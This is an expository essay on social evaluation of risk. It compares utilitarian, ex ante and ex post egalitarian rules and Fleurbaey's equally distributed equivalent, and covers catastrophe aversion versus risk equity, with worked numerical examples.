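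Grant and colleagues describe the extreme case, where everyone is very risk averse but the impartial observer hardly minds risk about which person she will be. She would like people to "know their fates" by the time they are born. That is a strange ideal for an impartial observer, and a good reason not to settle the matter solely by respecting people's attitudes to risk.

The last column shows that an observer can have both concerns. She prefers a toss to handing over the treatment, but would still rather face the toss as Ben. How the concerns balance depends on how strongly she dislikes inequality between people's prospects. However, she gives no weight to inequality in the results. If each person is indifferent between a toss that leaves one of them with nothing and a compromise that gives both the same, she finds the two options equally good, as Grant, Kajii and colleagues (2011) point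 out in *Equally-Distributed Equivalent Utility, Ex Post Egalitarianism and Utilitarianism*.

Either concern limits how an observer can use expected utility theory. Harsanyi's substitution principle covers identity lotteries, outcome lotteries and mixtures of the two. Dropping only the mixtures isn't enough to avoid a utilitarian sum. If there are three or more people and their preferences are varied enough, acceptance and the principle applied separately to identity lotteries and outcome lotteries already imply one. So an observer who wants anything else can't apply expected utility theory to the outcomes of policies as a whole.

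### Averaging certainty equivalents

When the observer squares Ana's expected utility, she is calculating Ana's certainty equivalent in welfare. An evaluator can do this directly, without the story about identities. She finds each person's certainty equivalent, applies a function v to it, and averages:

W = [v(CE₁) + v(CE₂) + … + v(CEₙ)] / n

The more concave v is, the more the planner dislikes inequality between the certainty equivalents. In *Robust Decisions for Heterogeneous Agents via Certainty Equivalents*, Balter and Schweizer (2021) propose this rule for planners such as pension funds, which choose one level of risk for many savers.

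Its great attraction is that certainty equivalents are all in dollars, however we scale people's utilities. When the evaluator added up utilities, her verdict on replacing a sure $9.50 with the toss for $16 or $4 depended on the scales. But the certainty equivalents are $9 for Ana and $10 for Ben on any scale. Their average is $9.50, so a planner with a linear v is indifferent, and one with a concave v rejects the policy. (There are other ways to fix the scale. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) gives axioms for the 0 to 1 scale, an approach known as relative utilitarianism.)

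The comparison between people is still there, but it is now implicit in the assumption that a dollar for Ana matters as much as a dollar for Ben. Balter and Schweizer acknowledge that their planner ignores differences in people's taste for money. This seems reasonable for savers of similar means, but much less so if Ana is rich and Ben is poor. When the danger is death or injury, we again need the observer's judgements of welfare.

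In their model, a planner decides what share of everyone's savings goes into a risky fund. Suppose the fund earns 4 percentage points a year more than a safe account, with a volatility of 20%. Each saver has a coefficient of risk aversion, which is 0 for a risk-neutral person and 0.5 for someone with square-root utility. In this example, a bold saver has a coefficient of 1 and a cautious saver has a coefficient of 4. The table gives the sure annual return, in percentage points above the safe rate, that each would find as good as the investment.

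| Share in the risky fund | Bold saver | Cautious saver | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (best for the bold saver) | 2.00 | −4.00 | −1.00 |
| 40% | 1.28 | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| 25% (best for the cautious saver) | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

If v is the logarithm, the planner maximises the last column and picks 40%, as would a single saver with the average coefficient, 2.5. The more the planner dislikes inequality, the smaller the share they choose.

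At the limit, the planner considers only the lowest certainty equivalent, in the spirit of Rawls. The most risk-averse person values any shared gamble least, so the planner chooses 25%, as the cautious saver would. Balter and Schweizer call this a dictatorship of the most risk-averse person. If one saver among 10,000 had a coefficient of 100, the planner would put 1% of everybody's money into the fund. However, the result depends on everyone facing the same gamble. If Ben faces the toss for $16 or $4 while Ana has a sure $12, Ben has the lower certainty equivalent, so a maximin planner would focus on him even though he is less risk-averse than Ana.

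Where people can face different risks, it is often better to let them choose. Balter and Schweizer prove that if the planner offers the best possible menu of a few options, each saver picks the one the planner would have assigned, so nobody gains by pretending to be more cautious than they are. A short menu is enough. If the coefficients lie between 1 and 10 and v is the logarithm, the benefit from taking risk could be about three times as high with a tailor-made option for each saver as with one option for all, but at most 1.37 times as high as with two options and 1.09 times as high as with four. Menus might work for medical treatments too, but they can't work for national defence or the location of a chemical plant, because people can't each choose their own risk.

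A common v also doesn't explain why society should dislike inequality to any particular degree. One tradition treats an unequal distribution as a lottery over whose place you will occupy, but then it is unclear whose attitude to risk should be used to value the lottery. Eden (2020), in *Welfare Analysis with Heterogeneous Risk Preferences*, suggests letting everyone value it, then treating their valuations as a new lottery, and so on. Suppose one person has $16 and another has $4. An equal chance of each amount is worth $9 to Ana and $10 to Ben. An equal chance of $9 or $10 is then worth about $9.49 to Ana and $9.50 to Ben. The values soon converge to just under $9.50, the equally distributed equivalent of the original $16 and $4.

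### Is it fair to expose the people who mind least?

Suppose half the town's 10,000 residents are like Ana and half are like Ben, and a plant must go near one half or the other. It would expose each person nearby to a risk of death of 1 in 1,000 at the site near the Anas, or 1.9 in 1,000 at the site near the Bens. Expected deaths are 5 at the first site and 9.5 at the second, so Harsanyi's observer, who weights everyone equally, chooses the first. The observer who uses u² for Ana and u for Ben chooses the second, because the 1 in 1,000 risk would lower each Ana's certainty-equivalent welfare by almost 0.002, slightly more than the 0.0019 by which the greater risk would lower each Ben's.

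That is a lot of extra deaths to accept because the Anas dislike risk. A dislike of inequality barely helps, because nearly everyone's certainty equivalent is close to 1. Taking square roots of these equivalents leads to the same conclusion.

The Bens can also complain that tolerating a risk is not the same as volunteering for it. Ben will gamble when the odds are good enough, but he gains nothing from the plant and, like Ana, would rather live far away from it.

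In a market, bold people take on risk because somebody pays them to. *Heterogeneous Risk Preferences and the Welfare Cost of Business Cycles* (Schulhofer-Wohl 2008) studies an economy in which people can insure against every risk. Cautious people buy insurance against downturns, and bolder people sell it. These trades lower the welfare cost of business cycles for everyone, and the boldest people gain from the cycles. An official who puts the plant near the Bens gives them the risk, as a market would, but doesn't pay them for it. If the Anas compensated the Bens, the objection would be much weaker, at least for harms that money can make up for.

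Policymakers can also easily mistake poverty for tolerance for risk. Suppose a dangerous job would raise a poor worker's welfare from 0.2 to 0.6 and a richer worker's from 0.8 to 0.9, and that both are neutral about risk in welfare. If death counts as 0, the poor worker would accept the job at any risk of death below two in three, and the richer one only below one in nine. An official who measured risk tolerance by the jobs people take would conclude that the poor worker cares less about danger, and might expose him to more of it.

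In principle, Grant and colleagues' observer doesn't make this mistake, because she compares two people's attitudes only to similar risks, whose possible results are equally good for both. But to do that, she has to know how well off people are, not just what they choose.

Misinformation calls for a different correction. If Ben accepts the plant because he thinks it is safer than it is, he is mistaken about the odds rather than tolerant of risk. In *A new puzzle in the social evaluation of risk*, Fleurbaey and Zuber (2022) would have the evaluator respect the best assessment of people's interests rather than attitudes that may be flawed. On their view, she should correct for ignorance of the probabilities and for biases such as an exaggerated fear of losses or attachment to the status quo. This deals with the clear cases, but it is harder to know what to do about someone who understands the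 odds and has lived with danger for so long that he has stopped minding it.

### Can attitudes to risk count when there is no risk?

Fleurbaey and Zuber have also found a deeper difficulty. It concerns how we compare one person's situation with another's, even before we add anything up. They start with three principles:

- If one situation is at least as good as another whatever happens, it is at least as good overall. This is dominance, applied to individual situations.
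- For a person with given preferences, one prospect is at least as good as another exactly when it has at least as high an expected utility.
- When there is no risk, attitudes to risk are irrelevant. If two people have the same sure outcome and rank all sure outcomes alike, they are equally well off.

Fleurbaey and Zuber prove that no ranking satisfies all three. In the earlier toss for $16 or $4, Ana and Ben are equally well off with $16 if it comes up heads, and equally well off with $4 if it comes up tails. So by dominance, Ana with the toss is as well off as Ben with the toss. Ana finds the toss as good as a sure $9, and Ana with $9 is as well off as Ben with $9, so Ben with the toss is only as well off as Ben with $9. But Ben finds the toss as good as a sure $10, which he prefers to $9.

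The generalised utilitarian observer who uses a different φ for each person avoids this result by giving up dominance, as does anyone who compares people's certainty equivalents. In an example from Fleurbaey and Zuber, a person with square-root utility has an even chance of an income of 10,000 or 40,000, and a risk-neutral person has an even chance of 9,000 or 37,000. The first person's certainty equivalent is 22,500 and the second's is 23,000, so the evaluator judges the first person worse off, even though she will have more money whatever happens.

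Suppose an education programme could make the next generation less risk averse, at a cost they would have to pay themselves. It might raise their certainty equivalents, so the evaluator plans it. But once the outcome is known, the programme would only make them poorer, so she cancels it, as she could have predicted from the start. Fleurbaey and Zuber therefore think dominance is probably the worst of the three principles to give up.

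An evaluator might reply that she is choosing a site for a plant, and will never have to decide whether to turn Ana into Ben. That is a fair reply for many policies, but it doesn't work for those that affect people who don't yet exist and whose preferences we don't know, such as climate policy, which *Universal social welfare orderings and risk* (2025) discusses. It also doesn't fully defend the observer who respects attitudes in the treatment example, because she thinks it equally good for Ana or Ben to have the treatment, yet rates a coin toss between those results below either of them.

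Another option is to respect people's preferences only in cases without risk, and to judge all risks by one standard attitude. If that attitude is neutral, the evaluator will greatly overestimate how well off a cautious person is when facing a large gamble. In *Welfare vs. Utility*, Dietrich (2026) objects that Harsanyi tacitly made society neutral to risk in welfare, which overrules people's own attitudes. He proposes that society adopt their average attitude instead. This is less dismissive of people's attitudes, but if the evaluator judged every prospect by the average, it would again make no difference to her whether Ana or Ben faced the toss.

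The remaining option is to let attitudes to risk count even when there is no risk. The evaluator chooses a scale for each person's VNM utility and always compares people by these utilities. Fleurbaey and Zuber suggest treating risk aversion as a burden, so that a cautious person counts as worse off than a bold one even when both have been equally lucky. For example, we could set Ana's utility at twice the square root of her welfare, minus 1, which is below Ben's at every level of welfare except 1, where they are equal. The legal scholar Matthew Adler also compares people by VNM utilities, but his scale makes a cautious person count as better off than a bold one with the same welfare between two reference points. If everyone's utility runs from 0 to 1, for example, a welfare of 0.25 gives Ana a utility of 0.5 and Ben only 0.25.

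The choice of scale affects who gets help. Suppose Ana and Ben face no risk and both have a welfare of 0.49, and an evaluator who adds up utilities can give one of them a small gain. The evaluator gives it to Ben if she uses the 0 to 1 scale, and to Ana if she uses the scale that treats caution as a burden.

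## Should the evaluator judge people's prospects or the final results?

An evaluator who combines people's certainty equivalents works ex ante, because she values each person's prospect before comparing people. The question of whether this is the right order arises even when everyone has the same attitude to risk. Two new people, Ann and Bob, can illustrate it without differences in risk attitude. They are alike in every relevant way, their utilities are comparable, and each wants to maximize their own expected utility.

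### Diamond's coin

The evaluator has a prize that she can't divide. Whoever gets it will have a utility of 4, and the other person will have 0. She can give it to Ann or toss a fair coin to decide who gets it.

| | Given to Ann: heads | Given to Ann: tails | Tossed for: heads | Tossed for: tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Bob | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, used a case like this against Harsanyi. Ann and Bob have equal claims to a prize, so it is equally good for either of them to win. The substitution principle then implies that a coin toss between them is no better than giving Ann the prize, but Diamond thought the toss was fairer.

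A court has taken this view too. *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (Epstein and Segal, 1992) recalls the trial of a seaman named Holmes, who helped put passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a shipwreck in 1841. The judge held that the crew should have drawn lots, partly because nothing else could guard "against partiality and oppression". That part of his reasoning gives Diamond little support, since a utilitarian can also favour lots to keep officials honest. The harder case is one in which the evaluator is certainly honest and Bob still seems to have a complaint.

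The philosopher John Broome agrees that Bob has a complaint, but thinks it should be counted in Bob's utility. Suppose losing without having had a chance lowers Bob's utility by 1. Giving the prize to Ann then leads to utilities of 4 and −1, while the toss leads to 4 and 0 whichever way it lands. A utilitarian prefers the toss by 4 to 3, without violating any of Harsanyi's assumptions. Fleurbaey makes the same argument with a story about a mother who has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. Giving the treat to Abigail after a fair toss is a different outcome from just giving it to her.

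This works, but someone still has to decide how much a lost chance is worth, and an evaluator who may put anything into people's utilities can defend almost any ranking. Fleurbaey therefore lets utilities reflect only facts about a person's own life, such as having had a chance to win. He leaves out inequality between people, so that the evaluator has to state openly how much she minds it.

### Must the evaluator keep tossing?

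An ex ante egalitarian, who cares about equality between people's expected utilities, can favour the toss in a different way, by adding the square roots of Ann's and Bob's expected utilities. The sum is 2 if Ann gets the prize outright and about 2.83 if they toss for it.

But suppose they toss and Ann wins. The evaluator again has a choice between giving Ann the prize and tossing for it, and has just said that tossing is better. So it seems the evaluator should toss again, and keep tossing forever.

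Epstein and Segal answer that she should remember the first toss, because Bob has had his chance and no longer has an equal claim. In their example, two people need one indivisible unit of health and can share two units of money. Health is worth 10 to either of them, the first unit of money 2 and the second 1. The evaluator multiplies their expected utilities, which favours equality because two numbers with a given sum have the largest product when they are equal. Her best plan is to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money. Each then has an expected utility of 7, and the product is 49.

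Suppose Ann wins the health. If the evaluator starts afresh, keeping to the plan scores 12 × 2 = 24 and giving Bob all the money scores 10 × 3 = 30, so the evaluator breaks the plan. In Epstein and Segal's approach, the evaluator first adds to each person's amount what that person would have had if the coin had landed the other way, which is 2 for Ann and 12 for Bob. Keeping to the plan then scores 14 × 14 = 196 and breaking it scores 12 × 15 = 180, so the evaluator keeps to it.

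The product is one of the quadratic functions in their title. They assume that if two options are equally good overall but some people disagree about which is better, an even toss between them is better than either. They also assume that a lottery giving one of two equally good options a chance of one third, and the other two thirds, is as good as the lottery with those chances swapped. Together with a strong Pareto principle and continuity, these assumptions imply that the evaluator's ranking depends only on people's expected utilities and the squares and products of those utilities. For two people, the product equals the square of their average expected utility, minus the variance of their expected utilities.

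In *Consistent updating of social welfare functions*, Hayashi (2011) argues that a group, unlike a rational individual, should not ignore the past, because what people have already had, or had a chance of, affects what they can fairly claim now. Later judgements should also be consistent with earlier ones, which rules out tossing the coin again.

The same reasoning gives Epstein and Segal a reply to Harsanyi, who thought that nature's lottery at birth made other lotteries unnecessary. He asked whether we would want to use genetic engineering to reshuffle everyone's genes at random. Epstein and Segal agree that we wouldn't, because birth was already such a lottery and, on their view, a second one would make things worse. Likewise, if surgeons could swap organs without risk or cost, society shouldn't pick a healthy person by lot to take over somebody's failed kidney. They point out that a utilitarian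 has to be indifferent in both cases.

However, they don't say from what point in time the evaluator should count people's chances. If she starts before birth, then drafting whichever of two men has green eyes can be as fair as a draft lottery, because eye colour is random. Most people would think the green-eyed man has a grievance. If she starts today, his grievance counts, but she also ignores any good or bad luck the two men have already had.

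### What goes wrong with each rule

Remembering past tosses keeps the evaluator from changing her mind, but she still violates dominance. Suppose that, if Ann gets the prize outright, the evaluator can also give each of them an extra 0.1, so that Ann has 4.1 and Bob has 0.1. This final result is better than either outcome of the toss. The ex ante egalitarian scores it at only 2.34 and chooses the toss.

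With a prize, the ex ante egalitarian can at least say that the fair chance is worth the loss. This is much harder to say in an example from Fleurbaey, where climate change will either help the extreme latitudes and hurt the low ones or do the reverse, and nobody knows which. Suppose Ann lives in the far north and Bob in the tropics, and each has a utility of 2 if the climate stays as it is. If it changes, one of them will have 4.1 and the other 0. Each then has an expected utility of 2.05, so the ex ante egalitarian scores climate change at 2.86 and a stable climate at 2.83. She therefore prefers the change, although she would score either of its possible results at only 2.02, and whoever ends up with 0 gains nothing from the fact that the other might have been ruined instead.

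A utilitarian also welcomes it. She doesn't violate dominance, because she thinks a total of 4.1 is better than 4 however people share it. Many economists find this indifference to distribution the worst feature of her view. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024), in *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis*, argue that most applied welfare analysis rests on Harsanyi's sum and so may overlook distribution.

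The usual ex post egalitarian, who adds the square roots of people's final utilities, rejects climate change by 2.83 to 2.02. But suppose Ann and Bob face a single coin toss that gives them both a utility of 5 if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Both prefer the toss to a sure 2, since it gives each an expected utility of 2.5. The ex post egalitarian overrules them because she scores the toss at 2.24 and the sure 2 at 2.83. She wouldn't let them take the toss unless heads gave each of them at least 8. She can't justify this by appealing to inequality, since Ann and Bob end up equally well off in every case.

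Some economists have proposed a weighted average of an ex ante score and an ex post score. Fleurbaey objects that this combines the faults of both.

Computer scientists who design rules for group decisions face the same choice. *Ex-ante versus Ex-post* (2026) compares two goals for placing a facility that people want nearby. The first is to minimise the longest expected distance that anyone faces, and the second is to minimise the expected distance for whoever ends up farthest away. Suppose Ann and Bob live at opposite ends of a mile-long road, and a coin toss decides whose end gets a clinic. Each has an expected distance of half a mile, so the coin toss is as good as a clinic in the middle by the first goal, but twice as bad by the second, because one of them will certainly be a mile away.

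The paper also describes research on "best-of-both-worlds" rules for dividing goods, which require one kind of fairness in full and the other approximately, rather than averaging the two. For instance, a rule might require that nobody envies anyone else's prospect, and that afterwards nobody envies another person's share by more than one item. Diamond's toss meets both requirements, while giving Ann the prize outright fails the first. This is an attractive way to settle the original case, but it only separates acceptable divisions from unacceptable ones, and an evaluator who has to weigh a climate policy against its cost needs to rank the options.

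### The expected equally distributed equivalent

Fleurbaey looks for a ranking that has none of the three faults. He makes these assumptions:

1. Dominance: if a policy gives a better final result in every state, it is better.
2. Pareto for no risk: if there is no risk and a policy makes everyone better off, it is better.
3. Pareto for equal risk: if all people have the same utility as each other in every state, the evaluator prefers whichever policy gives them the higher expected utility.

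If small changes in people's utilities never cause a jump in the ranking, the rest follows in three steps.

First, the evaluator takes each state separately and finds the equally distributed equivalent of the final result. If she judges results by adding square roots, then 4 for one person and 0 for the other is as good as 1 for each, since √4 + √0 = √1 + √1. Second, she replaces each result with its equivalent. She has exchanged every column of the grid for an equally good one, so by dominance the whole policy is still as good as before. Third, everyone now has the same utility as everyone else in every state, so the third assumption applies, and she ranks policies by the expected utility that each person would have. This gives

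W = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + … + pₘeₘ

where p₁ is the probability of the first state and e₁ is the equally distributed equivalent of its result. If she judges results by adding up some function φ of people's utilities, then

e = φ⁻¹([φ(u₁) + φ(u₂) + … + φ(uₙ)] / n)

The assumptions don't require the evaluator to maximise expected utility. She averages over states because the people do. The formula differs from the usual ex post rule only in φ⁻¹, which turns each score back into a level of utility before she averages over states. Without it, φ makes her cautious about risk as well as averse to inequality. A utilitarian, whose e is the plain average, also satisfies the assumptions.

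The table compares the four rules, using square roots for all except the utilitarian one. Each figure is the level of utility that, if guaranteed to both people, an evaluator would find exactly as good as the option.

| | Utilitarian | Ex ante | Usual ex post | Fleurbaey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both have 2 for sure | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Opposite fates: one has 4, the other 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Shared fates: both have 4, or both have 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
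| Ann has 4 or 0, Bob has 2 for sure | 2 | 2 | 1.46 | 1.71 |

The last figure, about 1.71, is the average of the values for heads and tails. With heads, Ann has 4 and Bob has 2. The average of their square roots is about 1.71, which squared is about 2.91. With tails, Ann has 0 and Bob has 2, and the same calculation gives 0.5.

Only Fleurbaey's rule distinguishes opposite fates from shared ones. In the other three columns, the evaluator calculates a score for each person and adds the scores up, so it can't matter whether Bob is lucky when Ann is. *The ethics of intergenerational risk* (2017) similarly criticizes the standard way of adding up the welfare of successive generations for ignoring whether people have equal chances or equal results. Fleurbaey's rule takes account of equal results but not equal chances. It values Diamond's toss and the outright gift to Ann at 1 each, so an evaluator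 who prefers the toss still has to follow Broome and count the lost chance in Bob's utility.

In the town of 10,000, if death counts as 0 and survival as 1, the option with ten known deaths has a value of about 0.998 and the shared accident has a value of 0.999. The evaluator would accept almost a 2 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone in the town rather than let ten known people die, which is the opposite of catastrophe aversion.

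When many people face separate risks, the final distribution is often predictable, and the two ex post rules then agree with each other and disagree with the ex ante rule. Fleurbaey gives an example about insurance. Suppose the people least likely to fall ill are also the poorest, and the government can't tell who they are. If it makes everyone buy full insurance at a single price, the expected utility of the poor falls, because they mostly pay for other people's illnesses. An ex ante egalitarian therefore rejects the policy. But the worst off in the end will be the poor people who fall ill, and they gain from the insurance, so an ex post egalitarian who cares enough about inequality approves, even though the poor who stay healthy lose.

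Economists have also applied the rule to the distant future. Adler and Treich find a case of their cake problem in which a planner who follows the rule divides the cake exactly as a utilitarian would. In *Discounting, beyond Utilitarianism*, Fleurbaey and Zuber (2015) use the rule to revise the Ramsey formula, which economists use to set the discount rate on future benefits. One advantage of the revised formula is that dislike of risk and dislike of inequality can differ in strength.

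If people differ in their attitudes to risk, as Ana and Ben do, the third step needs more work, because they may disagree even about a prospect they share. Suppose the numbers now stand for welfare and the evaluator maximises expected utility. She can then use Harsanyi's weighted sum for the third step only. If Ana faces a toss between 4 and 0 while Ben has a sure 2, the equivalent is a shared toss between 2.91 and 0.5. Ana, with her square-root utility, finds that toss as good as a sure 1.46, and Ben finds it as good as a sure 1.71, so the evaluator's figure lies between the two. The figure is the same if Ben faces the risk and Ana is safe, because the shared toss is the same. The evaluator takes account of both attitudes but is indifferent to who carries the risk, unlike an observer who uses a different φ for each person.

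### Do informed preferences come first?

Under the full Pareto principle, opposite fates are as good as a sure 2, because Ann and Bob are each indifferent between the two. Under Fleurbaey's rule, opposite fates are worth 1. Harsanyi advised egalitarians to give up the Pareto principle before rational choice, but his critics mostly gave up rational choice first. It isn't obvious what could justify overruling people who agree.

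Fleurbaey answers that the two people agree only because they don't know how the coin will land. If they knew, the winner would prefer the toss and the loser would prefer the sure 2. Economists normally give informed preferences more weight than uninformed ones, and many already distrust agreement between people who assign different probabilities. Fleurbaey extends this distrust to agreement between people who share the correct probabilities. The evaluator doesn't know how the coin will land either, but she knows that one person will win and the other will lose, and if she is impartial she doesn't need to know who will win.

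This explains why she can respect Ann's and Bob's wishes when they share a fate. If the coin lands heads, both would have wanted the toss, and if it lands tails, neither would. She knows no more than they do about how it will land, so she has no better guide than their expected utilities.

The argument shows that the agreement is fragile, but not that the evaluator should side with the loser. A utilitarian can accept all of it, weigh the winner's gain of 2 against the loser's loss of 2, and remain indifferent. The loser takes priority only if the evaluator already minds inequality. One might also object that if the world is truly random, Ann and Bob aren't ignorant of anything, because no fact yet settles how the coin will land. Fleurbaey replies that most practical risks do come from ignorance, and that even in a random world, somebody who knew the final state would know more than people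 do beforehand.

Private bets are a bigger problem for an ex post evaluator. Suppose all 10,000 residents have a utility of 2, and each would like to exchange it for an even chance of 5 or 0. If they all bet on one coin, the bet is worth 2.5 under Fleurbaey's rule, so the evaluator approves. If each tosses their own coin, about half will win and half will lose. The bets are then worth only about 1.25, so she disapproves, even though each resident faces the same odds and doesn't care how the neighbours do. An ex ante evaluator would approve in both cases, and it is hard to see whom she would wrong.

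Fleurbaey argues that although the rule evaluates outcomes, it doesn't follow that a government should forbid the bets, because stopping people from doing what they want may leave them equal but miserable. He also argues that holding people responsible for the risks they choose is no reason to ignore luck, since gamblers control their choices and not their luck. But he allows that an evaluator could judge gamblers by what they would have had if they had been prudent. Everyone who bets would then count as having 2, and the evaluator would owe the losers nothing. This seems right for bets that people choose freely, though it doesn't help with the climate, which nobody chose.

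*A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* raises a problem that doesn't depend on anyone's attitude to risk.

The 2024 paper defends a modest version of the Pareto principle for lotteries. This principle compares a person's prospects only by stochastic dominance, which means that one prospect gives at least as good a chance as another of reaching every level of welfare. Whether their fates are opposite or shared, Ann and Bob each have an even chance of 4 or 0. The two cases are therefore equally good by this principle, whereas Fleurbaey's rule values opposite fates at 1 and shared fates at 2. The paper acknowledges that some egalitarians will reject the principle because it leaves no room for a separate concern about equality in the final result.

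*What is the general Welfare?* (2025) points out that society accepts some policies that treat people equally only ex ante, such as randomised medical trials. Doctors may assign patients at random only if nobody yet knows which treatment is better. Every patient then has the same prospect, but one group will probably do worse. If today's patients were all that mattered, Fleurbaey's rule would favour giving everyone the same untested treatment, because they would then share the same fate. But the trial works only because the groups get different treatments, and the results help later patients. Our acceptance of trials therefore shows that we will tolerate opposite fates for a good enough reason, and an ex post egalitarian can do the same.

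### When unaffected people change the verdict

In the last row of the table, Bob has 2 whatever happens, yet his presence lowers the value of Ann's gamble from 2 to 1.71. Bob's level of utility can even determine whether the evaluator approves of a gamble that doesn't affect him. Suppose Ann can exchange a sure 2 for an even chance of 5 or 0. If Bob has 0.5, Fleurbaey's rule with square roots values the gamble at 1.145 and the safe option at 1.125, so the evaluator approves. If Bob has 2, the rule values the gamble at 1.916 and the safe option at 2, so she disapproves. Her verdict changes from approval to disapproval when Bob's level rises above about 0.71.

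Fleurbaey notes that in real life only the dead face no risk at all. To decide on a flood barrier, the evaluator might need to know how well off medieval farmers were. She could leave the dead out, but then her verdict on a long-term plan may change simply because some of the people in her calculation have died. The other three rules avoid this because they score each person separately, but for the same reason they give the same score whether people share one fate or meet opposite ones.

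It would be natural to add one more assumption. If some people share an equal risk and everyone else faces none, the evaluator should follow the expected utility of those at risk. Fleurbaey shows that this conflicts with dominance as soon as the evaluator minds inequality at all. Consider three options:

| | Ann: heads | Ann: tails | Bob: heads | Bob: tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
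| Ann gambles | 4.01 | 0.01 | 2 | 2 |
| Both gamble | 2.99 | 0.99 | 2.99 | 0.99 |

Ann gambling alone is better than the safe option, because only she is at risk and her expected utility is 2.01. The safe option is better than both people gambling, because that would give each of them an expected utility of only 1.99. So Ann gambling alone is better than both gambling. But an evaluator who adds the square roots of people's final utilities prefers the result when both gamble to the result when only Ann does, by 3.46 to 3.42 if the coin lands heads and by 1.99 to 1.51 if it lands tails. By dominance, both gambling is then better than Ann gambling alone, which contradicts the earlier ranking. An evaluator who minds inequality less would face the same contradiction with a margin smaller than 0.01.

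His fourth theorem states the general result that anyone who accepts dominance and the new assumption must rank policies by a weighted sum of expected utilities. Suppose everyone's utility is fixed except Ann's. If the value of her gamble depends only on her expected utility, the equally distributed equivalent must rise linearly with her utility. The same is true for everyone else. The formula could still contain products, such as Ann's utility times Bob's, but if everybody has the same utility x, the equivalent must also be x. This rules out the products and leaves a weighted average.

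This is a stronger argument for a sum than Harsanyi's because it doesn't assume that the evaluator maximises expected utility, and it requires her to follow people's wishes only where nobody can object that someone among those at risk will predictably lose. Fleurbaey calls it a serious challenge to inequality aversion in general.

One of the ways he offers to live with this is to choose a rule for which unaffected people matter less often. In each state, the evaluator lines people up from worst off to best off. She then works out the expected utility of each place in the line and adds these up, giving more weight to the lower places. Suppose there are two places, and the lower has a weight of 2/3 and the upper 1/3. If Bob has 10, Ann is always in the lower place, and the evaluator approves Ann's gamble on an equal chance of 5 or 0, since its expected utility of 2.5 is more than the 2 she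 has without it. If Bob has 2, Ann could end up above or below him. The lower place then has an expected utility of 1 and the upper 3.5, so the gamble scores 1.83. The evaluator disapproves, because the score without the gamble is 2. Fleurbaey proves that rules of this kind are the only continuous and impartial ones that satisfy dominance and also respect people's expected utilities whenever nobody can change places.

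Under such a rule, the living may take any risks they like as long as they are sure to stay better off than their ancestors. Fleurbaey doesn't find it strange that the evaluator becomes more cautious when they might fall below that level, and compares this to the idea of sustainability. That idea is appealing as a reason to care about decline, but we could care about decline without making the amount of caution depend on exactly how many people in the past lived at each level of welfare. He also thinks that leaving out the dead would rarely cause trouble in practice, because few decisions affect only later generations.

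Another possibility is to require only that the welfare of the dead make no difference. *Inequality aversion and separability in social risk evaluation* (2013) shows that, among rules of Fleurbaey's type, only the utilitarian rule and a special multiplicative form meet this requirement. The multiplicative form can express any degree of inequality aversion, but only if people's utilities stay within certain limits. A simple version multiplies the utilities of all n people, which must be positive, and takes the nth root. If Bob is dead, his utility multiplies the value of every option by the same factor, so it can't change their order.

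But the number of dead people still matters. If Ann is the only person who has ever lived, the evaluator prefers an even chance of 4.5 or 0.1 to a sure 2, since the gamble averages 2.3. If Bob has lived and died, she takes the square root of Ann's utility times Bob's in each outcome. She then prefers the sure 2, because the gamble averages 1.22 and the sure option gives 1.41, both multiplied by the square root of Bob's utility, whatever it was. The more dead people there are for each living one, the closer she comes to adding up the logarithms of the living people's final utilities. That is the usual ex post rule, under which she would again overrule the living about risks that they all share and all want to take.

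## Is one large disaster worse than the same expected deaths spread out?

An evaluator who follows Fleurbaey's rule would rather risk one accident that kills the whole town than let ten known residents die. Many safety officials tend to prefer the opposite. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote that the public accepts many small accidents more readily than rare severe ones, even when the small ones do much more total harm (cited in Rheinberger and Treich).

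That would be an extreme form of catastrophe aversion, the preference for a less spread-out death toll. An even chance of no deaths or two deaths is more spread out than exactly one death, for example. In general, one distribution of deaths is more catastrophic than another with the same average if we can get it from the other by moving probability from middling tolls to more extreme ones. There is an equivalent test that uses utility functions f over the number of deaths. The number of deaths d has a more catastrophic distribution than d′ if

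E[f(d)] ≤ E[f(d′)]

for every concave f, meaning every f that treats each further death as at least as bad as the one before.

Risk equity is a preference for sharing danger more evenly. Formally, an evaluator has this preference if they approve of moving some risk from a person in greater danger to a person in less danger, as long as this doesn't reverse which person is in greater danger.

### Why even risks make the death toll less predictable

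Keeney (1980), in *Equity and Public Risk*, proved that these two preferences conflict. His proof assumes that people's risks are independent. Suppose two people have risks of death p₁ and p₂, with p₁ larger, so that both die with probability p₁p₂. If we move an amount of risk δ from the first person to the second, the probability that both die becomes

(p₁ − δ)(p₂ + δ) = p₁p₂ + δ(p₁ − p₂ − δ)

The last term is positive because δ is at most half the gap between the two risks, so it is now more likely that both people die. The expected number of deaths hasn't changed, so the probability that neither dies must rise by the same amount, and the probability that exactly one dies must fall. Including other people with independent risks doesn't affect this result, because they add the same random number of deaths before and after the change.

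*Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (Blanchet, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that we can apply to three people with enough protection for two. If two people get full protection and the third gets none, written (1, 1, 0), exactly one person dies. If all three share the protection equally, written (2/3, 2/3, 2/3), each survives with probability 2/3.

| Number of deaths | (1, 1, 0) | (2/3, 2/3, 2/3), independent risks |
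|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8/27 |
| 1 | 1 | 12/27 |
| 2 | 0 | 6/27 |
| 3 | 0 | 1/27 |

The expected number of deaths is one in both cases, but with equal protection there is a 1 in 27 chance that all three die. If an evaluator ranks policies only by the number of deaths and still prefers equal protection, her utility function over deaths must be what Keeney calls risk prone. She must think that the step from no deaths to one is worse, on the whole, than the steps that follow. She can avoid this by also considering who bears the risk. She can then value both equity and a predictable toll, but she has to trade one off against the other.

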